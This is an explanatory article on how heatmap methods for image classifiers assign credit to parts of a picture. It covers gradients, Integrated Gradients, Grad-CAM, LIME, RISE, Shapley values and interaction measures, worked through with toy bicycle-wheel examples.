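# Visualising which parts of an image jointly drive a classifier's decision

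## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision by parts of the picture?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian", "tennis ball" or "ladybug". Explaining one of its decisions by parts of the picture means finding which regions produced the highest score. The result is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks those regions. People want these overlays because the network consists of millions of learned numbers that a reader can hardly interpret. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that in radiology or industrial fault detection, it helps to know why a classifier has reported a problem. Researchers have proposed dozens of explanation methods, which often disagree about the same decision, partly because they answer different questions.

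### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each class. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that much of this research relies on.

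Each class in fact gets two numbers. The class score is the raw number, written s_c for class c, and it can take any value. The confidence is the probability that a formula called softmax computes from the scores of all the classes together:

P_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The probability of a class can change while its raw score stays the same. With only two classes and scores of 5 and 3, the probability of the first class is 0.88. If the second score drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score. Other researchers prefer the probability because it has fixed bounds and is easier to read. The two choices can produce different heatmaps.

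A convolutional network passes the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer of their network responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. The last layers combine these responses into class scores.

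A vision transformer first cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a patch often measures 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 picture yields 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so any two patches can affect each other from the first layer. In a convolutional network, distant regions can affect each other only after several layers, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The transformer computes the class scores from the final state of the classification token.

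### Hiding parts and watching the output

A part is any piece of the picture that a method treats as one unit. It may be a single pixel, a patch, the outline of a dog, or a superpixel, which is a small connected region of similar colour found by a segmentation algorithm. The most direct way to learn what a part contributes is masking, which means hiding the part, running the classifier again and comparing the results. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

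To compare such experiments, let S be the set of parts left visible, and let f(S) be the classifier's output for the chosen class when it receives only those parts. If the face and the ball are the only parts of interest, there are four values: f({face, ball}) for the intact picture, f({face}), f({ball}), and f(∅) with both hidden. Putting the grey square over the face compares f({face, ball}) with f({ball}). Each further part doubles the number of sets, so the 196 patches of a vision transformer give about 10^59. Computing f for all of them is infeasible, so every method samples some sets and summarises the results. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods follow this scheme and differ only in how they remove parts, which output they watch, and how they summarise the results.

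The first choice is hard because a convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers, so something has to replace any missing part. This replacement is called the baseline. It may be black, grey, a blurred copy of the region, or content that an image generator creates to match the surroundings. Covert and colleagues require that f(S) not depend on the hidden pixels. Blurring fails this requirement because a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain.

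Blacking out part of an image removes the pixels there, but it also adds black shapes that can affect the classifier's decision. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and tested it on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Depending on the patches chosen, the network returned "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", which fit the pattern of black squares better than what was still visible of the worm. Across many photographs, its predictions had little to do with the picture once a quarter of it was black. Retraining the network on partly blacked-out pictures reduced the problem. The group could avoid it with a vision transformer, which accepts a shorter list of patches, so the missing ones can be left out without a replacement. With patches of the flatworm photograph removed, the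 transformer classified it as either "flatworm" or "sea slug".

So f(S) always depends on both the classifier and the method used to hide parts of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show how much the hiding method can matter in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using an output that is the product of two inputs, x₁ × x₂, where both equal 1. Against a baseline where both inputs are 0, two standard methods give each input half the credit. Rerunning one of those methods against a baseline where the first input is 1 and the second is 0 gives all the credit to the second input. Both results are valid because they describe changes from different baselines.

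### Three questions behind one coloured picture

A person looking at a heatmap may want to know where the evidence lies, which parts depend on each other, or which parts would be enough alone. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ even when there are only two parts. Suppose three classifiers are given a picture of a bicycle. The parts are its front and rear wheels, and f is the output for "bicycle".

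| Imaginary classifier | f(∅) | f({front}) | f({rear}) | f({front, rear}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels add up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both wheels are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either wheel is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A method that treats interchangeable parts alike and hands out credits that sum to the full output must give each wheel 0.5 in every row, so the three heatmaps are identical. They reasonably show where the evidence lies, but they don't show whether the wheels need each other. That depends on how much the rear wheel adds when the front one is hidden and how much it adds when the front one is visible. In the first row, it adds 0.5 in both cases. In the second, it adds nothing when the front wheel is hidden and 1 when it is visible, and in the third this is reversed. The first two classifiers reach the full output only when both wheels are visible. The third reaches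 it with either wheel alone, so a picture that shows only one of them leaves out an equally good answer.

Real classifiers are less tidy than the table. A set of pixels that is enough to produce a class on its own may stop being enough when more of the picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for smallest sets of pixels that still produce the original class when a mask covers everything else. They found such a set for a photograph of a ladybug, but uncovering a handful of further pixels changed the classifier's answer to "eft", a young newt, even though it classifies the complete photograph as a ladybug. Whether a set is enough also depends on how much confidence is required. For a photograph of a washbasin, their smallest set preserved the class at a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the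 whole picture.

We can ask where the evidence for a decision lies in more than one way. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may settle the choice between two breeds but have no bearing on whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Unless a heatmap is labelled with its question, viewers have to guess which comparison it shows. The paper argues that most methods support only the first kind of question, "Why husky?".

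### One decision, the whole classifier, and the human eye

The explanations described here are local, meaning that each concerns one decision about one picture. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues produced an image of each kind. For the global image, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the score of a class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The result shows several typical features of the class at once and doesn't correspond to any photograph. For the local image, they took a particular photograph and ranked its pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the class score. A local heatmap made for one picture of a husky is evidence about the classifier's decision on that picture, but it takes many pictures to establish whether the classifier relies on the same cue for huskies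 in general.

The part of a picture that produces the strongest response inside the network can differ from the part that most affects the classifier's decision. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test pictures, the strongest response in the fifth layer was to the lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

Simonyan and colleagues called their local images saliency maps, and the name has stuck as a synonym for heatmap. This is unfortunate because the term already had a meaning in the study of vision. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, used it for a map of conspicuous places in a scene. Their model, inspired by the early visual system of primates, uses the map to select locations for closer analysis in order of salience. The map does not describe a classifier's decision. Maps of recorded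 eye movements also look similar to heatmaps, but *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021) stresses how differently they are produced, since eye-movement maps come from tracking a person's gaze during a brief view of the picture, while heatmaps come from the activity in a layer of the network.

Comparisons of human maps with classifiers' heatmaps usually find low to medium similarity. Müller and colleagues list three possible reasons: the classifier may use unsuitable regions, the heatmap may be wrong about which regions it uses, or people may be wrong about which regions matter. The similarity alone is not enough to determine which reason applies. In one experiment in their review, Liu and colleagues found that maps of human gaze matched what a network relied on better than the output of four explanation methods did, although the people had not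 been explaining the network.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to pictures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

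Faithfulness and plausibility do not imply each other, because faithfulness depends on the map and the classifier, whereas plausibility depends on the map and the viewer. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and many viewers will conclude that the method is broken. Most viewers will be happier with a map that highlights the hull, even though it misrepresents what the classifier used.

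*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing two heatmap methods on a classifier of hand signs. One method marked compact areas around the fingers, while the other marked the whole hand and a little beyond. The compact maps were less faithful. When the classifier received only the region they marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, apparently because the area around the fingers had also carried evidence. Some of that fall may be due to the masking itself, as with the black squares in the flatworm example, but the more faithful method is certainly not the one a person would choose by eye. An implausible map can also be a sign of sound evidence. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, describes correct answers that rested on the surface and lines of a sports court,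 where people had attended to the players.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier. Anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the classifier and would not need the explanation. Comparing the map with the correct label or the true outline of the object also fails, because wrong decisions need explaining as much as right ones. In their worst case, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for how the program made the prediction. Faithfulness has to be checked against the classifier itself, for instance by masking the parts that the map ranks highest.

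They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and one can always find a picture on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which classifier and on which pictures. One of the conditions they identify applies to heatmaps, which can be faithful only where the parts contribute independently of each other. The first bicycle classifier meets that condition and the other two do not. For the classifier that needs both wheels, a heatmap that gives each wheel a credit of 0.5 marks the right parts but doesn't show that either wheel is worthless without the other.

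## How does a heatmap divide the credit among parts?

A function of two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work and where they disagree. Let x₁ and x₂ describe how visible two parts of a picture are, from 0 (replaced by the baseline) to 1 (fully visible), and let the classifier's output be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The output is 1 when either or both parts are visible, so this is the bicycle classifier for which either wheel is enough. The picture to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture, so there is one unit of credit to divide. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that several common methods give neither part any credit.

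### The gradient and saturation

The simplest method measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show the influence of each one. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it by one in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture I₀. The weights are then the derivatives of the class score:

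w = ∂s_c / ∂I, evaluated at I₀

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass.

In the example, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the point where f stops rising, so a small change in either input has no effect and both derivatives are zero. The gradient map is blank even though the two parts raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. When an image contains more evidence than is needed for the classifier's output, a small change to any piece of that evidence makes no difference. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, but the product is still zero when the derivative is zero.

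Real networks seldom saturate so completely, and their gradient maps are more often misleading than blank. A gradient map correctly shows which pixels would alter the score if they changed a little, but it doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to the score.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat region by measuring the gradient on the way to the picture as well as at the picture itself. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and brightens it in a straight line until it becomes the picture x. The credit of pixel i is its total change in value multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

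IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in each input, which is 1, gives each input a credit of 1/2.

The two credits add up to 1, which is the difference between the output on the picture and the output on the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for any network that is smooth enough. For a small step along the line from the baseline to the picture, the change in output is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's gradient times the change in its value. Adding up these sums over all the steps shows that the credits total the whole change in output. A program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which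 Sundararajan and colleagues found was enough to approximate it within 5%. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the difference in output, and using more points if they don't.

The credits depend on the baseline and the path, so completeness alone does not determine them. A pixel that has the same value in the picture and the baseline always gets zero credit, so black pixels get none when the baseline is black. The path matters too. If we reveal x₁ completely before starting on x₂, the output reaches 1 during the first stage and x₁ gets all the credit, which still satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. Economists had already studied the same rule as a way to share the cost of a joint project, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the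 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies it as the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974. Researchers are still looking for better paths, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep completeness but may not give equal credit to inputs with identical roles.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the credit inside the network. It starts with the whole output at the top and hands it down one layer at a time. If neuron k holds relevance R_k, then neuron i in the layer below receives a share proportional to what it fed into k:

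R_{i←k} = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i, and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. Suppose k has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2. The inputs then receive relevance shares of 3/2 and −1/2. The negative share marks an input that reduced k's total input. Each neuron adds up the shares it receives from above and divides the total in the same way, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

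The conservation rule requires every layer to hold the same total relevance as the output. Like completeness, it doesn't determine how that total should be divided. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count as evidence against the class. They therefore treat conservation as one constraint among several.

The basic rule also suffers from saturation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the rule reduces to gradient times input in networks built from piecewise linear units, which include most image classifiers of the time. In the example, f can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the max term is 0 and the output comes entirely from the constant 1, so neither input gets any credit. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, fixes this by handing down differences from a baseline. Between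 (0, 0) and (1, 1) the max term falls from 1 to 0, which accounts for the whole rise in the output. Each input caused half of that fall, so each gets 1/2.

Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT follow the wiring of the network, so the credits they assign can depend on that wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that return the same output for every input, and both methods gave them different credits. Integrated Gradients always gives such networks the same credits because it uses only the function that the network computes.

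### Grad-CAM: credit for regions

Pixel-level maps tend to look grainy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) gives up that resolution and uses the last convolutional layer, which responds to recognisable pieces of objects and still preserves their locations. This layer outputs a stack of feature maps, one per filter. Each map is a coarse grid of responses, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks that the group tested.

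The method first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map A^k. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s_c / ∂A^k_ij

Finally it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive part because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM for "cat" marked only the cat, and its map closely resembled one made by sliding a grey patch over the picture, with a small fraction of the computation. The method generalises class activation mapping, which worked only on networks with a particular final layer. The values of L need not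 add up to the class score, so Grad-CAM lacks completeness.

The averaging step loses information. If a feature map supports the class on the left of the picture and opposes it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and it drops out of the result. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the average and multiplies each cell's response by that cell's own gradient. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with the dominant spatial pattern in the gradients and combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans in which tumours fill only a few percent of the picture, its brightest point fell on the tumour 71% more often than that of HiResCAM, the strongest of its eight competitors. Combining layers helped most with small objects, adding 21 percentage points for the smallest tested and 1 point for the largest. These figures measure how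 well a map locates the tumour, not how faithful it is to the classifier.

### Hiding one part at a time

The remaining methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion, which goes back to the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, gives each part the amount by which the output falls when that part alone is hidden. With N for the set of all parts, the credit of part i is

f(N) − f(N without i)

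In the example, occluding either part lowers the score by 1 − 1 = 0, because the other part alone keeps it at 1. Occlusion changes the input by much more than the tiny step measured by the gradient, but saturation still leaves both parts with no credit.

Prediction difference analysis refines the way parts are removed and compared. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace a patch with ten plausible alternatives, drawn from a statistical model of what usually appears next to the surrounding pixels, and average the classifier's probability over them. They then compare the odds of the class, p/(1 − p), before and after:

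weight of evidence = log₂ odds(with the patch) − log₂ odds(without it)

If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 2. A patch that is easy to predict from its surroundings gets little credit, since the replacements look much like the original. Negative values mark evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct answer, while parts of its white body counted against it, probably because they suggested the runner-up, "white wolf".

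The same experiments show that a heatmap depends on whether it explains a class's raw score or its probability. For a photograph of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps looked similar for all three because the same features support each kind, while the probability maps highlighted the ears, which separated one kind from the others. On the hardware of the time, the method took between 20 and 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

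### Hiding many parts at random

Hiding several parts together gets past saturation, because some of the trials remove both of the parts that cover for each other. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this with superpixels. It greys out random sets of them, records the classifier's output for each altered picture, and fits a weighted sum g to the results. The fit minimises

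Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z lists which superpixels are visible, and π(z) gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the credits. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of superpixels, ten in their image example, to have a coefficient other than zero.

The two-part function has only four possible pictures. If all four count equally, LIME's best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which gives each part a credit of 1/2. If each hidden part divides a picture's weight by three, the coefficients shrink to 1/4. They approach zero as the weighting concentrates on the intact picture, so LIME has the same saturation problem as the gradient. The credit therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The equal-weight fit also predicts 1.25 for the intact picture, where the true output is 1, so LIME does not guarantee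 completeness.

LIME cannot give credit to anything its superpixels do not separate. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of segmenting scanned documents for this reason. Some cues cannot be isolated by any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a behaviour that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain.

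RISE avoids segmentation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate thousands of random 7 by 7 grids of visible and hidden cells, enlarge them to the size of the picture with soft edges, shift them at random, and run the classifier on the picture under each mask. The value of a pixel is the average confidence over the masks that leave it visible:

S(pixel) = E[ f(picture × mask) | the mask shows the pixel ]

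RISE used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still contained background noise. In a photograph of sheep, the network also detected a cow, and RISE traced the "cow" answer to the one black sheep.

RISE values are averages of the classifier's output and do not divide it among the parts. In the example, with each part visible half the time, both parts get 1. A third part that the classifier ignores would get 0.75, the average output over all four combinations. Only the differences within a RISE map are informative, so uniformly high values do not indicate evidence. RISE is still used as a neutral baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks to test whether methods that use a network's internal structure benefit from doing so.

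### Shapley values

Occlusion gave both parts zero because it always removed a part from the complete picture. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over every stage at which a part could arrive. Imagine revealing the parts one by one in some order and crediting each with the change in output when it appears. In the order x₁, x₂, the first part gets 1 and the second gets 0. The other order reverses this, so each part averages 1/2. For M parts, the general formula is

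φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) show that among methods that give each part one number and add the numbers up, only this average, the Shapley value, meets three conditions. The first is completeness, and the second is that parts absent from the picture get zero credit. The third is consistency, which means that if a classifier changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every set, that part's credit must not fall.

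The number of sets makes the exact sum impossible for more than a few dozen parts. One way to estimate it is to draw random orders, reveal the parts in each, and average the changes. Every order needs about as many runs of the classifier as there are parts, which is 50 for 50 superpixels but 10,000 for the pixels of a small 100 by 100 picture. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the credits together with the same kind of fit as LIME but a different weighting:

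π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of visible parts, and C(M, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten superpixels, a set that shows one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a set that shows five has a weight of 0.0014. Sets that are almost empty or almost full get the most weight because they isolate the effect of single parts. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact there, which guarantees completeness.

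Two complete methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because it is always the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 1/2 because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between them as somewhat subjective. Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

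### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but a heatmap can be built from its attention weights. In each layer, these weights form a table of how strongly each patch draws on every other. Attention rollout multiplies the tables together from the first layer to the last to estimate how much each patch contributes to the classification token. It ignores the rest of the network and produces the same map for every class. LeGrad, published in 2025, instead uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, so its map depends on the class. TIS removes sets of patches entirely, so it needs no baseline.

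Learned attribution trains a second network to draw the map. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained their version, AHA, on two common scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and averages the classifier's confidence as they are removed, so lower is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and higher is better. They compared AHA with other methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard transformer with 16-pixel patches and averaging over black, grey and blurred baselines.

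| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined on each picture | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.547 |

Grad-CAM comes last by a wide margin. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues found it close to its rivals on a convolutional network, with a deletion score of 0.123 against 0.122 for LIME and 0.108 for RISE. The two experiments used different baselines, so their absolute scores can't be compared, but a method's rank on one architecture need not carry over to another.

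AHA's lead should be treated with some caution, because the table scores it on the quantities it learned to optimise. TIS did better than unrefined AHA on insertion, and also on a test that dims each pixel according to the map, where the classifier's score fell by 11% on average with TIS and 16% with AHA. Unlike every other method in the table, unrefined AHA draws the map in one pass, without testing how the classifier responds to changes in that picture. Its map is a prediction, learned from other pictures, of what such a test would find. The refined version takes three further training steps on the picture itself, using the classifier's responses to it.

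### From numbers to colours

All these methods produce a grid of numbers, which a program turns into the colours a person sees. Suppose four neighbouring parts, A to D, have credits of 8, 2, 1 and −4. The table shows these credits after common treatments, with the strongest value rescaled to 1 each time.

| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.5 |
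| Take absolute values | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Keep only the positive part | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Clip at 2 and −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average each part with its neighbours | 1 | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.3 |

Part D can appear as evidence against the class, as the second most important part, or as irrelevant, depending on how the heatmap's values are processed. Clipping keeps one extreme value from making the rest invisible, but it also makes A and B look equally important. Smoothing removes grain, and here it also changes C from weak evidence for the class to weak evidence against it.

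Published maps differ in how they display credit. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and keep the largest value across the three colour channels, so their maps cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues show only the superpixels with positive credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use two displays in the same paper. They multiply everyday photographs by the credits, so that unimportant regions go dark. For retinal scans, they draw positive credit in green and negative credit in red over a grey image. The colours show that the edges of lesions counted towards the diagnosis and their interiors against it, a difference that absolute values would have hidden by merging the two into a single bright spot.

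Enlarging a coarse heatmap by interpolation adds detail that was not measured. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map has one number for every 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The map looks crude when drawn as blocks, but interpolation gives it smooth contours that seem to follow the object. Patch-level maps from transformers have the same limitation.

Colour scales can also make heatmaps hard to compare. Most programs stretch the scale to fit each map, so a map whose largest credit is 0.01 can look as intense as one whose largest credit is 0.9. Colours can also change meaning within a single figure. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, use red for strong evidence in their Grad-CAM maps and blue for strong evidence in the occlusion maps beside them. To compare two heatmaps, a reader needs a labelled scale with zero marked on it.

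### One number per part

Behind the different formulas, the maps have the same structure. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and several Shapley-based methods all describe the classifier near one picture by a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z_i is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Integrated Gradients fits the same form, with the baseline output as φ₀. Grad-CAM and RISE also assign one number to each location, but they do not divide up the output in this way.

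For all three imaginary bicycle classifiers, with φ₀ = 0 and a credit of 1/2 for each wheel, the sum predicts an output of 0.5 when only one wheel is visible. That is correct if the wheels' contributions add up, too high if both wheels are necessary, and too low if either is enough. Because the credits are the same in all three cases, no choice of colours can distinguish them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs. To show that two parts are both necessary, or that either is enough, an explanation needs a number for the pair as well as one for each part.

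## How can the effect of parts acting together be measured?

The three imaginary bicycle classifiers illustrate how to measure the joint effect of two parts. We call the one that needs both wheels AND, the one that accepts either wheel OR, and the third the adding classifier. Let f(1) be a classifier's output when only the front wheel is visible, f(2) its output when only the rear wheel is visible, and f(12) its output when both are.

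Starting from the intact picture, hiding one wheel lowers the output by 1 for the AND classifier, by 0 for the OR classifier and by 1/2 for the adding classifier. These drops tell the classifiers apart, but they make poor credits. For AND they total 2, although the output is only 1, and for OR they total 0. Shapley values correct the totals but come to 1/2 per wheel in every case. The missing number is the interaction of the pair, which is what the rear wheel adds when the front wheel is visible minus what it adds otherwise:

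[f(12) − f(1)] − [f(2) − f(∅)] = f(12) − f(1) − f(2) + f(∅)

| Classifier | Drop when one wheel disappears | Shapley value of each wheel | Interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1/2 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Adding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 |

The interaction is positive if the two wheels together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they raise it by less.

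The general idea behind this is non-additivity. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines a group of inputs as interacting if the output f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. The two wheels interact if f cannot be written as a function of the front wheel plus a function of the rear wheel. A dog's ears, nose and eyes interact as a trio if f cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each depend on only two of those parts.

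Whether parts interact also depends on which output we measure. Suppose the log-odds of "bicycle", log(p/(1 − p)), are −4 with no wheels visible, and each wheel adds 2, so the wheels don't interact on this scale. The probabilities are 0.02 with no wheels, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.28. The wheels seem to reinforce each other only because the same step in log-odds produces a bigger step in probability near 0.5.

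### The Harsanyi dividend

For larger groups, we have to subtract everything that the smaller groups inside them already explain. The Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced for cooperative games in 1963, does this exactly:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} f(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of the group S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. For a single part, the dividend is f(1) − f(∅). For a pair, it is the interaction in the table above. For three parts, it is

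f(123) − f(12) − f(13) − f(23) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) − f(∅)

Adding the dividends back together recovers the output for every possible masking of the picture:

f(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} I(T)

A group's dividend is added to this sum only if all its members are visible, which is why Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) interpret each dividend as an AND relation in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. If three regions of a dog's face have a joint dividend of 2, masking any one of them removes the whole 2 from the sum.

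Dividends also explain why the three bicycle heatmaps are identical. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. The AND classifier has a single dividend of 1, for the pair, so each wheel gets 1/2. In the OR classifier, each wheel has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1, so each wheel gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the adding classifier, each wheel has a dividend of 1/2 and the pair has 0, so each wheel again gets 1/2, and the credits alone don't show which dividends produced them.

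### Fewer numbers than groups

With n parts there are 2^n dividends, which is too many to show. Most methods therefore report a number for each part and each pair, and need a rule for handling the larger groups.

A classifier might recognise a bicycle from any two of three parts: the two wheels and the frame. The interaction of the wheels is 1 when the frame is hidden, because the classifier then needs both wheels, and −1 when the frame is visible, because either wheel is then enough. The Harsanyi dividend of the wheels is 1, since it is calculated with the frame hidden. The dividend of all three parts is −2, which corrects for the overlap between the three pairs.

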